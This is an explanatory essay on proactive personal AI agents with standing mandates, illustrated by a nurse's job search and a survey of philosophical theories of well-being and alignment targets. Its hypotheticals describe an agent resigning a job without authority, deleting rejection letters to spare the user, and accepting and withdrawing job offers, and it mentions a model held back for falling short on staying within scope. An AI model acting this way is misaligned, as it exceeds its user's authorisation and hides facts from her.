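# AI agents that look for opportunities in their user's interest, and how they can misjudge that interest

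## What is a personal agent that looks for opportunities?

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person through that person's accounts, data and tools. It can read email, open websites, fill in forms, send messages and, with permission, spend money. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text for the person to use, an agent can also submit a job application or place an order at a shop. By autumn 2026, Meta, OpenAI and a startup called Instinct all offered such agents. The companies market them as proactive, meaning that they start work or make suggestions without being asked each time.

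Many of the tasks people give these agents are routine, such as booking a table or sorting an inbox. A more ambitious use is to have the agent look for and pursue things that would benefit its user, such as a cheaper contract, a better job or a person worth meeting. To do this, the agent has to judge what is good for the user, and it may act on a wrong judgement in the user's name before anyone notices it.

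### A nurse and her standing mandate

Suppose a nurse tells her agent, "Look out for a better job for me," without setting a deadline or listing any requirements. This is a standing mandate, a lasting, open-ended request that the agent acts on many times. The agent may read job advertisements every morning for a year, compare dozens of jobs with her current one, and write to several employers.

She hopes that it will find an opportunity, meaning an option that she does not yet have or know of and that would leave her better off if she took it. The second half of that definition makes the work hard, because an agent can recognise a vacancy from the advertisement alone but needs some view of what is good for this particular nurse to tell whether it is an opportunity.

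The user's interest is what is good for her, which may differ from what she says, chooses or wants at the moment. The evidence about it can conflict. Her stated preference is what she says she wants, which is more money. Her revealed preference is what her choices suggest she wants, and for two years she has turned down better-paid weekend shifts. Her informed preference is what she would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. She likes the sound of a private clinic in the next town, but she might like it less if she knew that its nurses are on call two nights a week.

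An agent cannot measure its user's interest directly, so it has to work with a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as pay, the number of advertisements she clicks on or the share of suggestions she approves. Any of these can go up while her life gets worse. For example, if the best-paid job in the region also has the worst rota, a search that ranks jobs by pay will put it first.

An approval step is a point at which the agent must get the nurse's consent before continuing, for example before sending an application. Loyalty means that the agent puts her interest before that of its maker or of anyone who pays it, such as a recruitment firm with posts to fill.

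### Four kinds of help

The nurse could use the same software in less demanding ways, such as asking it what a community nurse earns. She frames the question and judges the answer, and the answer has no effect unless she acts on it.

She could also give the agent a task, such as applying for a particular job by Friday. She has then chosen the goal, and the agent chooses the means, such as which version of her CV to send. OpenAI released an agent of this type in July 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025) includes a sample request to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. The agent has some choice in what to buy, but anyone can check afterwards whether the ingredients for four breakfasts arrived.

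An agent that makes unprompted suggestions takes the initiative but leaves the action to the nurse. For example, it notices an advertisement and mentions it to her. OpenAI's Pulse, which prompts the user instead of waiting for a prompt, is an agent of this kind. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) quoted Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, as saying that it is meant to help people make progress "even when you don't think — or know how — to ask". A poor suggestion takes a minute of the nurse's attention, but it has no further effect unless she acts on it.

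An agent with a standing mandate to pursue opportunities can both take the initiative and act on its user's behalf. For example, it might decide that a job is worth having, write to the recruiter, ask about the pay band and put an interview in its user's calendar. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, warned that systems that act rather than just recommend could, with little input from users, "damage someone's reputation, leak sensitive medical information, or even deplete bank accounts". Fast Company Middle East quoted her statement in its coverage of Meta's agent.

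Besides having more power to do harm, an agent that looks for opportunities must decide which options count as good. When the nurse names a post, she defines success herself, but when she asks for something "better", she leaves that judgment to the agent. Suppose one vacancy pays a tenth more than her present job but has rotating nights, and another pays the same as her present job and ends at five every day. Which is better for her depends on how much money an evening at home is worth to her. If she has never said, the agent will use a figure it inferred from her behaviour or learned in training.

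The agent then applies the same standard to decisions the nurse never sees. If it shows her five posts and discards ninety, it can learn something about its standard from her reactions to the five, but she won't complain if it mistakenly discarded the best of the ninety. A mistaken standard also harms her again every morning until the mandate ends. And the standard goes out of date. If she starts an evening course in March, her interest is no longer what it was when she gave the mandate in January, even though its eight words haven't changed.

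### From research assistants to consumer agents

The idea predates the technology that now makes it practical. *Proactivity in an Intentionally Helpful Personal Assistive Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2007), a position paper from the research institute SRI, proposed office assistants that would anticipate "user needs, opportunities and problems" and act on them on their own initiative. It sketched the forms proactive behaviour might take and the technical obstacles to building it, but reported no working product.

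The assistants that reached the public in the following years did less. Apple bought Siri in 2010, and in October 2026 Hindustan Times called the result "disappointingly moronic". The investor M.G. Siegler told the paper that the new agents differ mainly in working proactively, while earlier assistants only reacted to explicit requests.

OpenAI's products show the change in stages. Its 2025 agent carried out tasks the user named, and Pulse made suggestions. A later product, ChatGPT Work, added Scheduled Tasks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, these can run once, repeat on a timetable, respond to an event or monitor something for changes. One example is checking a set of dashboards each morning and sending a summary. This work is ongoing, but unlike the nurse, who has not named the jobs, the user has told the agent which dashboards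 to check.

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI launched dots, which it describes as always-on agents, on 29 September. Instinct, which is about a year old and can be reached through ordinary messaging apps, had already drawn attention. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* names Google's Gemini Spark as another competitor, and The Indian Express adds Microsoft's Autopilot and Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Some of these products act as colleagues at work, and others run errands. In October, Hindustan Times still judged that Google and OpenAI were pitching their agents more at business than at consumers.

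The market-intelligence firm Sensor Tower estimated that Meta's Muse app had 10.9 million downloads in its first 40 days and 2.5 million daily users on 16 October, although it worked only in the United States and Canada (Infobae, *Muse, app de IA de Meta, superó los 10 millones de descargas*, 2026). Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports similar figures from Mark Zuckerberg, who told investors that Muse had over 10 million users and that around a quarter of them used it daily. Some of this growth came from advertising, as Sensor Tower estimated that Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending in October. The retention figures are more informative, though the comparisons differ. Infobae reports that Muse kept 23% of its users after 14 days, against 16% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok together, while Hindustan Times reports that Muse's retention was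 about the same as ChatGPT's.

Instinct had a waiting list as it grew. The company said its user numbers were rising by about 10% a day, about half of the people who signed up still used it weekly after the first month, and about 40% connected a credit card within three weeks. Nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed these figures.

These numbers show that millions of people will let an agent act for them and that many will give it access to their money, but not how many have given one a mandate as open as the nurse's. Zuckerberg said that shopping was the most common use of Muse, with more than a quarter of users averaging purchases of over $200. Meta plans to charge sellers fees on these purchases. Asking an agent to "find me something nice for the living room" is closer to the nurse's mandate than ordering a named pair of shoes, which is a specific task.

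OpenAI first offered dots only to subscribers on its Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, and to some business customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the reporter Sabrina Ortiz that the feature needed a great deal of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI learn how people use it. Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026) that on 2 December OpenAI extended dots to the Plus plan, which costs $20 a month, and to Plus and Pro users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where regulatory approval had taken longer. The offer is for adults only. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) puts ChatGPT's paying subscribers at more than 100 million, so a very large number of people could now give a dot a standing mandate.

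### What Muse and dots may do alone

Both products run on a separate computer in the maker's cloud and keep working after the user closes the app. Both let the agent take some actions by itself and require consent for others, but they differ on which actions need consent.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that takes a goal from its user, draws up a plan and acts on it without waiting for further instructions. Muse can use websites, fill in forms and negotiate with other parties for the user. It must check with her before what Meta calls sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. She also decides which apps Muse connects to and how much access it has, so she can let it read her email but not send any. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs on the same machine but is isolated from Muse. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel allows it,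 and the Sentinel asks the user for permission when needed. The user can inspect a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

On these terms, Muse could read job advertisements for the nurse all week and draft an application, but it would stop before emailing it. It is less clear whether Muse would stop before submitting an application through a form on the employer's website, or before replying to a recruiter who starts a chat about salary. Meta lists filling out forms and negotiating among the things Muse does for people, and either could commit her to something as firmly as an email would.

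Muse also makes unasked suggestions, drawing on details the user mentioned once or material the user has saved. In Meta's example, Muse turns a recipe video into a grocery list. Users can make Muse more or less likely to do this, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. Meta's launch announcement describes no separate rules for when Muse has no assignment.

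OpenAI has such rules for dots. A dot without a task does what the company calls "proactive research" in the user's connected apps. The Indian Express reports that in this mode it can only read, so it cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser. An idle dot can therefore find and report an opportunity but cannot pursue it. Ortiz set up a dot with little more than a tap and soon received unprompted observations that "honestly amazed" her. She had been a sceptic, which gives her reaction some weight, but it is one reporter's experience and she does not say what the observations were.

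Once the user assigns work, other limits apply. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*, explains that she gives the dot a goal and sets boundaries for what it may do by itself. A standing mandate presumably counts as such an assignment. If so, the nurse's eight-word mandate permanently removes the read-only limit, and she then relies on the boundaries she has set and the approval steps to protect her.

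OpenAI's approval rules are stricter for purchases than for other actions. The company promises users of its payment feature, Wallet, that "you review and approve every purchase", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Global Reach of AI Agents Dots to ChatGPT Subscribers*. A dot also asks before other important actions, but OpenAI's December update reduced how often it asks again about operations the user has already allowed, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も* (2026). The update also added a screen where the user can see what the dot is working on and monitoring, and stop a task.

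A single consent can thus cover many later actions. Anthropic's browser extension, for example, lets its model Claude operate websites. If a user picks "always allow" for a site, Claude can take any number of actions there without asking, and Anthropic warns on the extension's help page that some may be unintended. Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. If the nurse chose that setting for a jobs site, she would be approving messages to recruiters neither she nor the agent had found yet.

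### Misreadings, scope errors and factual errors

All these controls govern what an agent may do, but they cannot ensure that it understands what its user wants. In a launch message quoted by The National (2026), Zuckerberg described Muse as an agent that "understands your goals". An agent can respect every permission and still pursue the wrong thing.

A misreading is a mistaken belief the agent holds about the user's interest. Suppose the user is a nurse who has complained about her rent in an email to a friend. The agent, which has her general consent to apply for suitable jobs, concludes that money matters most to her and applies for the best-paid night job in the city. It has read the advertisement correctly and stayed within its authority, but it is wrong about what matters most to her.

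A scope error is an action beyond what the user authorised, whether or not the agent understood her interest. For example, an agent might find a job that would suit her perfectly and resign from her current one so that she can start on time. It may be right about the new job, but she never allowed it to resign for her. Developers treat scope errors as a separate problem. CBS News reported that an OpenAI safety executive said, the day before the company launched dots, that it was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen just short of its standard for "staying within scope and authorization". Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

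The agent can also get a fact wrong. It might mistake a full-time salary for a part-time one, or confuse two hospitals with similar names. The result is then useless to the nurse, even if the agent is exactly right about what she wants and does only what she permits.

These failures can look identical from the outside. Suppose the nurse is annoyed to find an interview for a night job in her calendar. The agent may have believed that she would not mind nights, misread the rota, or sent the application despite knowing that she wanted to see every one first. The remedy depends on which of these happened. Checking the advertisement against the employer's own site would catch a misread rota, and a technical block on sending would stop an unauthorised application. Neither would correct a false belief about what she wants from her working life. An approval step might, but only if the request shows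 her the night shifts and she reads it carefully before approving.

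## What counts as a person's real interest?

An agent can be wrong about what its user wants from her working life only if there is a fact about what she wants. Philosophers and economists have proposed several accounts of what that fact is, and these give different answers even in ordinary cases. Suppose the nurse's agent finds her an offer from a hospital in another city. The job pays 20% more than her present one, all its shifts are at night, and she would have to move away from her sister, who now lives ten minutes from her. Is it a better job for her?

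Philosophers often start from Parfit's classification in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to hedonistic theories, the best life for a person is the happiest one. According to desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils her desires. According to objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Software designers tend to start instead with proxies that a program can record, such as what the user typed, said or clicked.

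### Instructions, statements and choices

The simplest standard is the instruction itself. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) reports fairly clear agreement among technical researchers that nobody wants an agent to follow instructions extremely literally. The nurse's instruction also leaves its key word, "better", undefined. An agent could comply literally by forwarding the night job, or every advertisement in the country with "better" in its title.

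An agent might instead aim at what the nurse meant, and so understand that she does not want to hear about jobs in dentistry. But Gabriel points out that some intentions refer directly to values, as when someone tells an agent to "do what is best for everyone". The agent then has to understand those values before it can carry out the intention. "A better job for me" is an instruction of this sort. Intentions can also be faulty, even when clearly expressed, and they don't cover situations the person never considered. The nurse had not thought about leaving the city when she gave the mandate, so she had no intention about it.

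The offer is good by the nurse's stated preference, which is for more money. But she probably meant more money with the rest of her life roughly as it is, and didn't say so because any colleague would have guessed it. What people say they want also depends on when they are asked. The nurse might say "money" on the day her rent is due and "sleep" after a double shift. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of how AI researchers use the idea of preference, cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on this point.

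Her choices suggest the opposite. If she has refused better-paid weekend shifts for two years, she is unlikely to give up her nights for 20%. But she may have refused them because she spends Saturdays with her sister, and then the move counts against the offer more than the nights do. Or she might dislike the manager who runs the weekend shift, and then her refusals are no evidence against the offer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the general point that a preference, in the economist's sense, only orders two options and leaves out the reasons for the ordering. Without those reasons, an agent cannot tell how the person would want the preference extended to options she has not faced. An agent that looks for opportunities has to extend her preferences all the time.

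People's choices also reflect their mistakes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (shaped by what the person was able to get). Someone can click on a link without benefiting from it. *Position* (2024), which surveys the goals that researchers set for AI, lists the further difficulty that people have preferences about how others behave. The nurse may dearly want her sister to leave an unpleasant boyfriend, but the nurse is not obviously better off when that happens.

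### Which desires count?

Parfit raised a similar problem for the theory that a person's life goes better whenever one of her desires comes true. He imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wanting the stranger to recover, and never seeing him again. If the stranger later recovers without Parfit's knowledge, it is hard to believe that this makes Parfit's own life better. He therefore considered a narrower theory, the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life.

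The nurse's wish to be a good sister is about her own life, so it counts, even if she never learns whether it came true. Parfit's example is a parent in exile whose children do badly because of mistakes he made in raising them. On the Success Theory, this is bad for him even though he never hears about it. Similarly, if the nurse moves away and her sister struggles alone and hides it, the move may have been worse for the nurse than she will ever realise.

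We must also choose whether to add up desires one at a time. Parfit imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug, and every morning from then on you wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and you have a lifetime supply. You would rather not be an addict, but that wish is weaker than the craving, which you satisfy every day. If we add up fulfilled desires, that person made you better off by addicting you. Parfit found this implausible and preferred to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole.

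An agent's designers could easily make the mistake of summing fulfilled desires. Suppose the agent sends the nurse a tempting vacancy every morning, and each time she feels a small urge to open it and does. The agent serves her very well by a count of fulfilled urges, though she might prefer, on reflection, not to think about jobs over breakfast. With the night job, a summing agent would weigh the many small purchases that 20% more pay allows against one wish to live near family. If that wish is about how she wants the next ten years to go, it outweighs the purchases on Parfit's preferred version.

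Desires can also depend on the choice they are supposed to settle. Parfit describes an evening when he could go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and would not regret either choice. He compares how strong the desires would be, so if he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have stayed in, staying in is better for him. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives a harder case, in which someone would prefer to be single if she married and to be married if she stayed single.

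### The fully informed self

People sometimes want things out of ignorance. A nurse may want a night job because she mistakenly believes it rotates to days after six months. Many philosophers have therefore turned from actual desires to informed ones, an idea they have developed in stages.

The moral philosopher Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a person test her desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which she repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind and sees which desires survive. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles, which is close to the nurse's case. Brandt advises the professor to ask whether he would prefer the new position after the therapy. The nurse could do the same. Suppose her dislike of nights comes from one dreadful month as a trainee on an understaffed ward. She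 repeatedly pictures the new ward, with its staffing and its quiet hours. Her dislike should count against the offer if it remains, but not if it fades.

Simply asking what a fully informed person would want is a flawed test of her interest, because the added knowledge changes her and what she needs. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up the session times, but her fully informed self already knows them and has no desire to look. Similarly, the nurse should ask the hospital whether her night shifts are permanent, although a version of her who knew the answer would not want to ask.

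Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids this by making the informed self an adviser. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the passage, in which Railton imagines an actual person, A, and an idealized version of him, A+. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of A's body, psychology, circumstances and history, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. A's good is what A+ would choose when asked "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's actual position.

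In the case of the night job, A+ knows how badly the nurse sleeps by day, how many weekends she would really travel back to see her sister, and what she would do with the extra pay. A+ may sleep well herself, but she is advising someone who does not. The theory can't settle whether the job is in the nurse's interest until someone supplies these facts, but it does explain why they matter, which a comparison of pay alone would not.

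An adviser who is an improved version of the nurse is appealing partly because the standard still comes from her. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, considers the problem that a person might have no reason to care about her own good if it had no link to her motivations. The improved adviser seems to keep that link while leaving room for the nurse to be mistaken.

The improvement can require judging a person's values as well as correcting their factual errors. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes several people whose present attitudes seem mistaken. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unfeeling robot. Betty is passionate about a cause only because she wants to impress her friend Beatrice, and would drop it if she realised this. Alfred is simply wrong about a fact, but correcting Betty means deciding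 that her wish for honest motives outranks her wish to impress, which is a judgment about her values. Similarly, if the nurse wants a famous hospital on her CV partly to impress an old classmate, an agent that discounts this wish is deciding which of her values matter more.

### Can the adviser do the job?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable, partly because a person has many informed selves. The nurse at thirty and the nurse at sixty may give different advice even if each has all the facts, and the theory provides no way to choose between them.

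Sobel's main argument is that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. An adviser who had spent ten years working nights in a strange city would no longer see life near her sister as someone who had never left it would. So Sobel considers an adviser who lives each life in turn, loses her memory after each, and gets all the memories back at the end. But remembering a life from a different point of view is not much like living it, and the process might drive her mad. Even if she stayed sane, she might see her ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

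These puzzles reflect a more general worry that the limits the theory removes are part of what makes us value things as we do. Murphy (1999) quotes this worry from Sobel in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. The nurse treasures an evening with her sister partly because she has so few free evenings, and it is unclear how a being with no such limits would value that evening.

According to Norlin's review, Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) makes two arguments against full information accounts. One is that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and her fully informed adviser may not share her cares, since grasping every option requires emotional capacities that she may lack. Norlin compares this with someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self recommends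 it.

Rosati also argues that no such adviser could exist. A life of close attention to other people and a life of cheerful insensitivity each require and produce a certain kind of person, so choosing between them is different from choosing an ice cream. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Carlsmith extends the worry by imagining that "full information" requires a brain the size of a galaxy. His galaxy-sized self recommends a world of light bouncing between tiny mirrors and compares it to abstract jazz, but cannot explain why it is good. Carlsmith doubts that he would have to agree with the recommendation.

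The most useful of several replies is to require less knowledge of the adviser. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts in which the adviser knows everything. If the adviser knows only what this person is capable of knowing, most of the difficulty disappears. Rosati herself describes ordinary optimal conditions, in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Murphy also allows that a theory with a more modest information condition might escape both critics' objections. On a calm Sunday, with the rota, the rents and a frank account from someone who works there, the nurse is still recognisably herself, and she has reason to take the advice she would give then.

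In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answers the complaint that the adviser is limited to the person's current motives by counting the person's ideals among those motives. The nurse might wish that she cared less about money. Beaulieu's adviser would take that wish into account, while one built only from her present cravings would ignore it. On lives that can be known only by living them, a comment printed with the LessWrong essay points out that having lived a life does not always improve one's judgement of it. A heroin addict, for example, thinks heroin is an excellent idea. In the essay *Against utilitarianism*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern objects that no standard could meet Sobel's demand that the adviser never err.

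The philosopher David Enoch, quoted in a reader's comment on *Against utilitarianism*, raises a deeper objection. We make sure a watch has good batteries because we want it to show the correct time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, checking the batteries would be pointless. So if the adviser's preference makes something good for the nurse, why must the adviser be well informed? The requirement makes sense if the adviser is tracking something that is good for the nurse regardless of the adviser's preference, but the theory's defenders usually deny that anything is.

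Enoch's objection matters more to a philosopher who wants a definition than to an agent that has to decide. An agent can use the question "what would she want if she knew this?" to learn what is in her interest, while leaving open what makes it so. The LessWrong essay makes the same distinction for "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to derive a powerful AI's goals from what people would want under better conditions. The essay suggests simulating several versions of a person, developed along different paths, and letting them vote and trade as a parliament. Sobel's many voices would then have a way to reach one answer, although a badly selected parliament could be full of people driven mad by their lives. Nobody can run such a simulation of the nurse, but an agent can carry out a modest version by giving her the facts she lacks and asking her again.

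### Is there a true preference to find?

Even a modest appeal to informed preference suggests that the nurse would have a definite preference if she weren't confused. Economists have argued about whether people have such preferences since experiments began to show that people choose differently when only the presentation of the options changes. A common response is to treat these shifts as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a person as a rational agent with coherent preferences inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no good psychological or philosophical grounds for believing that this inner agent exists.

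The nurse is keen on the offer when the agent describes the job by its annual salary but not when it describes a typical week of work, though both descriptions are accurate. To correct her "mistake", the agent would need to know which reaction was mistaken, and it can't find that out by reasoning better. She may have no settled preference between extra money and free evenings until she sits down to form one.

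Carlsmith reaches a similar view from philosophy. Humans have a jumble of beliefs, habits and feelings, with no single slot where one could read their goal, as there might be in a simple imaginary robot. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe preferences as things people construct from reasons and values. They cite experiments in which some preferences are incomplete, meaning that a person neither prefers one option nor considers the two equally good. Their own example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to material security without political freedom.

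If the nurse wants the job because she has misread the rota, correcting her mistake is still an improvement by anyone's standard, including her own. But if she may be making her preference rather than discovering it, the agent has less reason to overrule what she says in favour of a "real" preference it has calculated. As a middle way, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to decisions people reach after longer thought. If the nurse has slept on both descriptions and still wants the job, her answer deserves more trust than her first reaction to either, whether she discovered the preference or made it.

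### Pleasure

On hedonistic theories the agent can ignore most of this, because what matters is how the user's life feels to her. Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, states the view as a theory of what welfare is, on which a person's life goes well for her if and only if she experiences it, or its main ingredients, as agreeable or satisfying. Whether the night job is in her interest then depends on how years of daytime sleep, a fuller bank account and fewer visits would feel. Her own forecast is only evidence, because she may be wrong about how she will feel.

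Deciding what to add up is difficult. Parfit notes that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving an intellectual problem and knowing that one's child is happy share no single sensation. In his view, pleasures are alike in that people want them while they have them. He cites the philosopher James Griffin's example of Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. A theory that ranks states of mind by preference puts Freud's clear thinking above euphoria, although euphoria is more pleasant in the usual sense.

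The classic objection to hedonism is that people care about more than their own states of mind. *Well-Being* (Hawkins, 2015) lists the standard examples, such as a spouse who is happy only because she does not know that her partner is deceiving her, and the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which could give someone any experiences at all. Suppose an agent applies to ten hospitals for the nurse, all ten reject her, and the agent deletes the letters to spare her feelings. If she never finds out and would have gained nothing from knowing, hedonism gives no reason to think that the deletion harmed her. Most people would think it did, and they would not want such an agent.

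### Adaptive preferences and goods on a list

If we judge a person's interest by her desires or pleasure, we rely on her responses, which her circumstances shape. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, the philosopher Jon Elster called preferences adaptive when people come to want only what they can get, without noticing the change. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and to the position of women. Someone who has lived with very little may say that she is content and ask for no more, and a government that relies on her wishes will conclude that she needs nothing.

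Suppose the nurse once hoped to specialise in intensive care. She stopped applying after two rejections, and now she says sincerely that ward work suits her better. What she clicks on fits this. An agent that learns from her behaviour will leave out specialist posts, so she will never see the evidence that might revive her hope. If the night job includes specialist training, an agent that follows her present preferences will give the training no weight.

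Asking what a person would want if she were better informed corrects for ignorance, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences adapted to oppressive or addictive surroundings need not rest on ignorance. A nurse can know every fact about intensive care and still not want to work there. But not every adjusted preference is damaged. Another nurse, who gave up a plan to work abroad because she wanted to stay near her sister, may have changed her wishes deliberately and be glad of it. Elster distinguished this kind of deliberate change from that of the fox in the fable, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach without noticing that his wishes have changed. The two can look alike from outside, so the agent might have to ask the user how she stopped wanting something.

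Objective list theories offer a standard that does not depend on the nurse's wishes. On Parfit's sample list, it is good for a person to know things, behave morally, use her reason, develop her talents, raise her children well and appreciate real beauty. Deception, manipulation and the loss of freedom or dignity are bad for her. An agent using such a list could judge that specialist training is good for the nurse even while she is indifferent to it, and that deleting her rejection letters wronged her.

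Some odd cases also favour the Objective List Theory. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who could do valuable work in applied mathematics but, fully informed, prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. On the Success Theory, that could be the best life for him. Parfit adds someone whose strongest informed preference is to cause as much undetected pain as possible. Most of us doubt that these lives are best for these people. Parfit rejects the defence that real people never have such preferences, because anyone who would give up the theory if someone did have them has already given it up.

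It is hard to decide who writes the list and how to weigh its entries. Training counts in favor of the night job and closeness to her sister counts against it, but a bare list doesn't rank the two. Loeb's worry about alienation also applies, since the nurse may see no reason to care about listed goods that don't appeal to her. Parfit didn't choose one theory and ended with a combined view, in which a good life consists of things like knowledge, rational activity and mutual love, together with strongly wanting them, and either half alone may be worth little. On that view, the training would benefit the nurse if she came to want it, but would do little for her if she only sat through it for the pay.

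### What AI researchers aim for

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with people's intentions or values, have adopted most of these standards. Gabriel (2020) distinguished six: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interest or well-being, and values. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers often confuse these standards. They match inferring a person's goals directly from her behaviour to revealed preferences, and describe filtering out her cognitive biases as an attempt to find informed preferences. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal applies informed preference to humanity as a whole. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes its description of what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished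 we were".

Gabriel himself favoured values, meaning moral beliefs and principles, because instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021, *The Challenge of Value Alignment*). Values also cover how the agent's actions affect people other than the user. If the nurse's agent accepts three posts in her name as insurance and then withdraws from two, this may serve her interest quite well but leave two wards short of staff at the start of the month. The objection to this rests on a principle about fair dealing, which a theory of her well-being doesn't include.

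Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They accept that a single score can work for narrow tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they are usually willing to trade price against quality, and an agent can learn how much of one they will give up for the other. But a job affects a person's money, health, family and ambition at once, and an agent can learn little about how someone weighs these from how they shop for groceries.

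They model such a decision in three stages. A person judges the options by each of her values separately, weighs those values against each other where she can, and then decides. The nurse might find the night job better for money and training but worse for sleep and for her sister, and she may not be able to combine those four judgements into one. An agent that goes straight to a single score hides the second stage, where the choice is difficult.

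They propose that an assistant be guided by the norms that suit its role, as a good human assistant would be, rather than by preferences. They think society has to decide collectively what that role involves, but they suggest several norms. The assistant should not assume it knows for certain what its user prefers, or apply her preferences from one part of life to another without good reason. When options are hard to compare, it should help her choose with the best information, without favoring any option. It should respect her underlying values, which can take priority over an immediate request, let them change through reflection or exploration, and avoid manipulating them. It should also respect other people, which may mean refusing to harm them.

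These norms fit the night job well. The agent would show the nurse the offer with the night shifts and the distance clearly stated, and would not tell her that 20% makes up for them. The norms help less with the ninety vacancies the agent discards before she sees anything. It can stay neutral between two options once both are on her screen, but to choose five from ninety-five it has to rank them by some standard. The search therefore still relies on the theories of well-being, even if the agent's role determines how it presents the results. How far an agent may act against preferences it considers mistaken is a further question of paternalism, which the theories mostly don't settle.

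The standards also differ in how much knowledge they demand, as the table shows for the nurse's offer.

| Standard | What the agent would have to know | What follows for the night job |
|---|---|---|
| Literal instruction | What "better" means, which the instruction does not specify | No verdict; reporting the offer complies with the request |
| Stated preference | What she says she wants, when she said it, and the conditions she left out | Favourable, if she would accept any conditions for more pay |
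| Revealed preference | Her past choices, the alternatives she had each time, and her reasons | Unfavourable, if she refused weekend shifts to protect her free time |
| Informed preference | The facts about the job and about her, and how she would respond once she had taken them in | Open until she knows how she would sleep and how often she would see her sister |
| Pleasure | How each life would feel over the years, which may differ from her forecast | Depends on whether tiredness and distance outweigh what the money brings |
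| Goods on an objective list | A defensible list, weights for its entries, and the effect of each job on them | Specialist training counts for it, distance from her sister against it |
| Norms of a good assistant | What the role requires, which of her values conflict, and where its own knowledge runs out | Show her the offer with its drawbacks and leave the choice to her |

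## How can an agent learn what is good for its user?

However its designers define a user's interest, an agent needs evidence about its particular user. It can ask the user, watch what they do, remember what it has learned, or predict their wishes from those of similar people. Researchers have measured how well some of these methods work, but the scores are easy to misread because a system can predict a person's answers fairly well just by knowing what most people answer. That knowledge is little help in serving a user whose wishes are unusual.

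### Asking

Preference elicitation is the study of which questions best reveal what someone wants. Each question takes the user's time, so it is worth asking only if the answer might change what the agent does. "Would you work nights?" is a good question for the nurse, since the agent could rule out a third of the vacancies if she says no. "Do you prefer large hospitals?" wastes her time if only one hospital is within reach.

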